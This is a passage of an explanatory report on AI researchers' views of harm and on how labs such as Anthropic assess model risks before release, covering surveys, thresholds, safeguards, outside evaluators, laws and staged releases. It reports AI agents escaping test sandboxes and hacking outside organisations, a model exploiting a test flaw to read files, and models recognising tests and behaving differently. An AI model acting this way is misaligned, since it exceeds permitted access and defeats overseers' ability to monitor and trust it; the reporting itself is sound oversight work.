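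Bao found the same pattern in the United States, comparing AI scientists with a 2020 survey of American adults. On a seven-point scale, the two groups thought it about equally likely that AI would displace workers (5.0 for scientists and 5.1 for the public) and give some people too much power (5.2 and 5.1). But scientists thought it much more likely that AI would improve people's health (5.3 and 4.0) and strengthen the economy (5.2 and 3.7). The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but both suggest that researchers are more hopeful than the public and not much less worried.

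Averages hide how people combine these views. In a 2025 article, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard divided scientists and the public into five types, according to how much risk and benefit each person expected. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results:

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
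| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The group sizes depend heavily on the statistical method. Bao's thesis, which appears to use the same survey of scientists, puts 21% of them in the sceptical group, over twice the share in the article. But the ambivalent group is the largest in both analyses, at about 41% of scientists.

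Those ambivalent scientists expect serious harm and carry on, presumably because they also expect a lot of good. They don't fit the simple picture of a developer who either hasn't thought about harm or ignores it for money. A member of the public who expects the same harm but little good could easily see carrying on as reckless.

The scientists also agree with a criticism on which the public rated them especially badly. In Annenberg's 2025 survey, the public's agreement that AI science creates unintended consequences averaged 3.67 out of 5, before the researchers flipped the scale. The scientists in Bao's study averaged 4.30 on a simpler statement, that AI applications will have unintended consequences. Even the most enthusiastic group of scientists averaged 3.89, so ignorance of the field can't explain the public's answer.

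Many researchers nevertheless attribute public concern about AI to misunderstanding. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), about 55% of the 671 researchers who were asked said that people's concerns about future risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In the UCL survey, more respondents named public misunderstanding than existential risk as their greatest worry.

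### Who replied, and when

The UCL survey's published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4% of those invited. The questionnaire was in English, and people who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to answer it.

That makes small differences between categories unreliable, but some results would hold even with a lot of bias. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%. For that share to reach 20%, they would have to be about one-seventh as likely to reply. If anything, people with such a serious worry might be keener to answer.

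A bigger problem is that the survey dates from 2024. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One survey respondent had written, "Nothing, it's just a software." Nobody knows how many of the 4,260 respondents would give the same answer today, so the survey is better evidence of the harms researchers could see in 2024 than of those they fear now.

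A smaller survey found much more pessimism, though it can't establish that opinion has changed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public in 2025. Among the professionals, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 83% of the public. But Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most respondents were European. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

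Loakman and Lin suggest that some professionals who take this negative view stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. That is possible, but people also stay in jobs for the salary or because they like the work.

### Calling harms important and looking for them

Many AI researchers supported examining harms before ChatGPT was released. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, all of whom had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions, including companies, should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly.

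In the same survey, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of that rise may come from a changed definition, since the later survey described safety as making systems more robust and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model, so most did not rule out keeping a dangerous model private.

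One of the conferences, NeurIPS, soon tried to put this support into regular practice. In 2020 it required authors to submit a statement of their work's possible effects on society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. It later replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that gives authors more guidance. In both cases, authors answer when they submit a paper, usually after they have done the research. A problem found then can still stop publication, but it is late to choose a different project or design.

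Interviews with computer scientists suggest that many rarely look for the unintended consequences of their work in advance. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 had built systems in their research, and nine had released something to the public. The interviewers asked whether and when they considered unintended consequences, and what got in the way. Most thought the subject important, but considering it was not a regular part of their research.

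In twenty interviews by Do and colleagues, computer scientists admitted that they seldom try to anticipate the consequences of their work. This is fairly credible, since people generally like to appear responsible. Twenty interviews can't show what share of computer scientists behave this way, but they can help explain why. Do and colleagues found two main obstacles, which were that researchers had no formal method for anticipating consequences and that universities reward fast progress and publication. A doctoral student who spends a month working out how fraudsters might use a voice-cloning tool has a month less to publish, and probably gets little credit for the effort.

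Do and colleagues also cite a warning by other scholars that calling a perfectly foreseeable effect "unintended" can help people avoid responsibility for it.

The lack of a method helps explain how researchers can expect harm in general and still miss a particular one. Answering "misuse" requires no method, and Karanam notes that few UCL respondents who gave that answer said what kind they had in mind. Foreseeing a harm in enough detail to act on it usually requires designing and running a test, such as one that finds that an email assistant forwards a user's invoices in 12 of 40 tries. Labs have formal procedures for this work, and many employ people to do it full time, so university researchers' habits are a poor guide to what labs do.

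### What people inside labs have said

Surveys of AI experts reach few lab employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which normally asks experts for their judgments over several rounds. It included 272 specialists in AI risk, but only nine worked for a company developing the most advanced models. Pew Research Center drew its "AI experts" from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The UCL survey's industry respondents could work for any firm, including one that only uses other companies' models.

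Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may also underrepresent researchers who work on products, and those are the people most likely to attend a launch meeting. Even a good survey of staff can't show what management decides.

Many researchers are somewhat suspicious of AI companies. A majority of respondents to the UCL survey thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues initially hypothesized that researchers help set AI's direction, but they concede that private capital and national security may matter more.

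*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, is the largest recent statement from inside the labs. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate pause. The tools might let governments and companies slow down together and check that nobody was cheating, although the letter doesn't specify any. The signatories turned to government because each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

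The letter is clear evidence of foresight because its signatories warned of a specific danger before it had happened. It is much weaker evidence of how common the view is among lab staff. Nobody took a sample, employees who disagreed had no way to record it, and those who didn't sign may have objected, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. The letter also doesn't contradict the UCL survey's 3.4%, because signing someone else's statement about one danger is different from choosing that danger over every other, and the two groups responded two years apart.

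The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So at least some people with authority over releases, and not only worried engineers, say they see the danger and can't deal with it alone.

If the competitive pressure is as strong as these leaders say, asking for a common rule is sensible, because a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground and the danger would remain. A sceptic can answer that asking a government for tools commits a company to nothing today, and that the leaders could already slow their own work somewhat. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have some sympathy with this objection. In a comment on the letter, he says he wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

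Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees have also urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on how the armed forces use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter is better evidence of a possible disagreement between staff and management than *Pacing the Frontier*, because the employees were asking their employers to refuse the military's demands.

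Employee pressure has worked at least once. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to provide AI to the US Department of Defense, and Zhang and colleagues write that Google decided not to renew the contract as a result. In their 2019 survey of researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, and lethal autonomous weapons are an unusually stark case. None of these surveys asked researchers what they would do if their employer released a chatbot a month before its testers were ready.

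## How do labs review a model's risks before release?

The largest labs follow a set procedure, unlike the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed. In a risk review, staff list the harms they will look for, test whether the model could cause them and compare the results with thresholds written in advance. They add safeguards and let outside evaluators try the model. Somebody then recommends whether to release it, and somebody more senior decides. If the company releases the model, it publishes a system card and monitors what happens afterward.

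Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it runs to more than 200 pages. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November after a similar review. Each version comes in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

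### Naming the harms

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers what the company calls catastrophic risks. In the Mythos 5.1 review, staff had to judge the model against four descriptions of danger:

- **Known weapons.** The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this CB-1.
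- **New weapons.** The model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind (CB-2).
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A misaligned system is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The worry is about systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide it.
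- **Automated research.** The model could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed them up, in a field such as weapons development or AI itself.

Anthropic also tests for cyberattacks, manipulation and many smaller harms, including bad advice to people in a mental health crisis. But this first step largely determines which findings can delay a release. If a harm has no threshold, a bad result may still worry the people in charge, but they have no rule for what they must do about it.

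### Testing what the model can do

Testers examine several snapshots of the model during training, including a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They test this version because a model that refuses questions about a virus may still be able to answer them in detail, and somebody might find a way around the refusal.

For the weapons tests, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They rated how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert in either field gave it a 4. The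 chemists' disagreement shows that these ratings depend on who gives them, and perhaps on how well that person uses a chatbot.

Another exercise used a harmless task to test whether the model can replace scarce expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

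That sounds close to the definition of CB-2, although these specialists were not among the handful of world-leading experts it refers to, and a written plan is far from a working product. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, raters found their plans only marginally feasible.

Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything over 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. In a third test, the model must design genetic material that would get past screening by companies that sell DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

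In cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 and its Fable twin were the most capable models Anthropic had released. The company also tested whether the model would run a covert influence campaign, and the helpful-only version scored within the range of one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because it used simulated people as targets. Those objections are fair, but they leave the company without an answer on a subject that worries the public a great deal.

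### Comparing the results with thresholds

The thresholds are written in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores meet them. For CB-1, Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 qualified, and treated the model as if it did. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, partly because the model lacked new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

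Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the later system card's estimate that reproducing some teams' biology reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but asks what number would have shown that it did. He says the general method is to gather a lot of data and then go by "vibes", though he thinks it usually produces good decisions.

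The threshold for automated research is more contentious. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short because the model could not replace the company's researchers and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress (two years' progress in one). In early November METR, a non-profit evaluator, published its own estimate. Mowshowitz reports that METR found AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold did not apply, which Mowshowitz thinks was wrong. If Anthropic was still using the same test, METR's central estimate was just below the required doubling and its upper estimate was well above it.

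METR's own position is milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The dispute is therefore about whether the warning should have been triggered. This matters because an early warning is meant to force precautions before the danger is obvious.

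Labs can also change the thresholds they use to rate risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and new weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such changes can have good reasons, such as replacing a vague definition, but ratings from two dates are directly comparable only if they refer to the same threshold.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet.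 The rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new model went outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic has not been able to rule this out. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit described in the Mythos 5.2 system card, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test and that this shaped its behaviour. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic acknowledged that these numbers reduce its confidence. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlights the 43% figure and argues that Anthropic gave almost no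 estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, which is needed to judge how far to discount the results.

### Adding safeguards

Because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, its policy calls for matching protections. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. The company also controls who gets exemptions, pays people who find ways around the safeguards, and guards against theft of the model. It believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low "but still not negligible".

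Classifiers also block harmless requests, such as a student's question about how a vaccine works. Anthropic accepted more of these errors than usual in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 because the model was so capable. This is some evidence that the company took the risk seriously, since customers whose ordinary work keeps getting blocked may go to a competitor. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which could be true if most of the blocks it removed were mistakes.

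### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, but it also gave outside evaluators access and says their findings contribute to its launch decisions. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could review and edit METR's summary before publication, but METR approved the final text.

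Such an evaluation can catch a badly wrong claim, but it isn't an audit. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, it said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR also didn't assess whether the model was misaligned. A reader who sees "external testing" in a system card could easily assume that outsiders had checked both compliance and misalignment.

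METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

METR later got much deeper access, including to internal data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, especially if the danger is that AI research is already moving too fast, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions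 and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

### Recommending and deciding

After testing, companies produce a recommendation, through a more formal process at some than at others. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions. At Anthropic, under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

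Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expanded the trust's role in April 2026. The trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. These new powers don't allow it to stop a launch.

In terms of the four claims about considering harm, the tests establish that the company foresaw the harm, and the safeguards are a form of action. The company decides how much weight to give the harm at the final meeting, and system cards disclose least about this step. They give the conclusion and the reasons, but readers rarely learn who disagreed, what alternatives the executives considered or how much a delay would have cost.

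### Publishing the results and watching afterwards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, every few months, a risk report covering all its models. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes several unfavorable results. The model gave bad answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Publishing these results suggests that the card is not just advertising. The results also show that a bad finding need not prevent a release.

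Some documents have a fuller version that only insiders see. Anthropic redacts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, partly to avoid revealing its defences to attackers. Its board, the trust and all full-time employees get the complete text, so the company would find it hard to tell the public one thing and its staff another.

Monitoring continues after testing and can uncover what the review missed. When Anthropic first looked for cases of its models breaking out of cybersecurity tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August 2026, while collecting data requested by METR, an outside evaluator, staff found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released the following month. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts,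 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The company reported what it found, but it had released Opus 4.6 without knowing about one of the most serious things the model had done in testing.

### How the frameworks compare

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The best-known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) came out less than five months after version 3.0, and the other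 four frameworks may have changed since the dates above.

| Lab | Main dangers covered | What crosses the line | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Abilities described in words, such as replacing scarce experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" ability to worsen existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" ability to open new ones | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
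| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, some forms of misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with earlier warning levels | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | A leadership team |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Failure rates on set tests | Staff assigned to each risk |

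The five labs mostly agree about which dangers matter and differ more about what counts as too dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High ability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability needs them during development too. xAI's main test for malicious use is instead whether the finished system answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions. That is easy to check, but it measures how well the safeguards work rather than what the model could do if somebody got past them.

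Several frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and check that it does not meaningfully add to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in an earlier version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, a model crosses the risk threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A rival's dangerous release therefore makes Meta's own model less likely to cross the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed.

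These clauses are sensible in that withholding a model prevents little harm if anybody can download a similar one that helps to make a weapon. But every lab can make the same argument about every other lab, and then the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Even without such a clause, a company can rewrite its own policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised to pause training or delay releases if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe, regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself, and an appendix covers its commitments in relation to competitors. The company said it would still delay development if it believed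 both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. It also argued that the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a line, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable governments, on its own. GovAI gives the change qualified support. Its researchers think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

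In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have joined Anthropic instead of a rival because of those promises, and can't easily undo that choice. Mowshowitz also describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, so he expects its exact wording to matter less than it otherwise would.

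GovAI's defence is reasonable, but if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise, it had benefited from the promise's reputation for more than two years. The pledge was good evidence by O'Neill's standard because keeping it could have been very expensive. The risk reports and outside reviews that the new policy emphasises make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they cost it much less than a pause would.

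The new conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. Whether Anthropic leads the field is a matter of opinion, and its own leaders decide whether the risk is significant. In a close race, several companies could honestly believe that another company is ahead, and none would have to slow down.

### Harms with many pages and harms with few

The page counts in the Mythos 5.1 system card's contents list give a rough idea of which parts of the review take the most effort. A short section can describe months of work, but the differences in length are large.

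| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour and automated research | 61 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Political and social bias, and elections | 7 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 |
| Child safety | 2 |
| Covert influence campaigns | 2 |
| Jobs | No section |
| Privacy | No section |

The British public's three most common worries are cybercrime, misinformation and the use of personal data without consent. Cybercrime gets thorough coverage. Misinformation gets much less, in the pages on elections, influence campaigns and the model's own factual errors. The use of personal data without consent has no section. Emotional dependence on chatbots has no heading either, although some of the mental health tests may touch on it.

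The consequences are also less clear when a model gets worse on one of these smaller subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model did worse than its predecessor on requests about tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Anthropic still released the model, and the declines may have been small and other safeguards may have made up for them. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for surveillance that the company could have used to judge the decline.

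There are good reasons for the imbalance. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it, so it deserves more attention than its rank in opinion polls suggests. Some common worries are also hard to test in a lab. A lab can ask biologists whether a model helps with a virus, but job losses depend on what thousands of employers do over several years. Holding back one model might only send those employers to a competitor. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, but an outside evaluator may have the model for only two weeks.

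But these reasons explain some of the gaps better than others. A lab can test before release whether a model reveals personal details or encourages a lonely user to avoid friends. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Earlier that year, however, it had removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, preferring to address it through usage rules and other policies. Labs could also do more after release, when they have real conversations to study and some harms are easier to see.

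A careful biological weapons test does little to reassure somebody who distrusts AI companies because of a teenager who talks only to a chatbot.

### What the law now requires

Pre-release risk reviews were entirely voluntary until recently, but laws in California and the European Union now require parts of them. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks helped shape those laws and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic explains how it meets its legal obligations in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

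California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

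The law mainly turns a company's own promises into obligations. The company can still weaken those promises, for example by dropping a commitment to pause, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not specify which tests a company must run, and it does not require outside evaluators or permission before a release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send regulators a report on each model before putting it on the market and, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to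 sign, though it must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that don't comply.

Both laws focus on roughly the same dangers as the labs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes its developer's or user's control. A gradual loss of a million jobs would not count. The EU code always requires companies to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the company first decides whether any of those is serious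 enough to assess in full.

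## When do labs hold a model back or release it in stages?

After a risk review, a lab has several options besides releasing the model to everyone or keeping it to itself. Labs often combine the options in the table below. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission.

| Option | Harm it can reduce | Cost to outsiders |
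|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions first | Misuse that needs the full model's ability | Researchers can't check claims about the full model |
| Selected partners | Attacks on important systems before defenders have fixed them | Everybody else waits, and the company picks who gets help |
| Identity checks | Anonymous misuse, because the company can trace and ban people | Users give up privacy, and those without an employer to vouch for them may not qualify |
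| Access without the weights | Copies with the safeguards removed, which nobody can recall | Users depend on a company that can cut them off |
| A weakened public version | Misuse in the blocked subjects | Some harmless requests fail too |
| Silence about methods | Copying of an attack before there is a fix | Nobody can check the claim or tell whether they are at risk |

Most people use chatbots without having access to the weights, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers that the companies control. Meta allowed looser access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta had no way to get them back.

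Labs disagree about how much to worry about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed a letter about these models in July 2026 and Anthropic did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called less capable open models "a public good" but wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous.

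Holding a model back usually gains only limited time. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how people use those months.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but when OpenAI announced it on 14 February, it released only a version with 124 million. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

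OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. News organisations around the world reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release.

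The delay was also easy to get around. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. Anyone who wanted a full-size model for spam could have used theirs more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

OpenAI used the nine months to study the harms it feared with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

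That finding doesn't settle who was right. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have discouraged misuse. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since a fake product review carries no sign of what wrote it. OpenAI's approach did let the company test a worry and drop it before doing anything irreversible.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine, which it described in March 2024, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners, including health and education organisations, and mentioned the risks of imitated voices in an election year. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also recommended that banks stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. A year later, TechCrunch reported that the tool was still unavailable to the public.

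This fear was harder to dismiss than the one about GPT-2. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The person who made the recording reportedly used another company's tool. OpenAI could keep its own product out of such schemes by withholding Voice Engine, but other companies were already selling voice cloning.

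### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write programs to exploit many of them without human guidance. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

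Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. A bank's engineers, for example, could find and fix a flaw before a criminal with a similar model found it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

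Anthropic described some of the flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash. This lets Anthropic keep an attack secret for a while without asking outsiders to rely entirely on its word.

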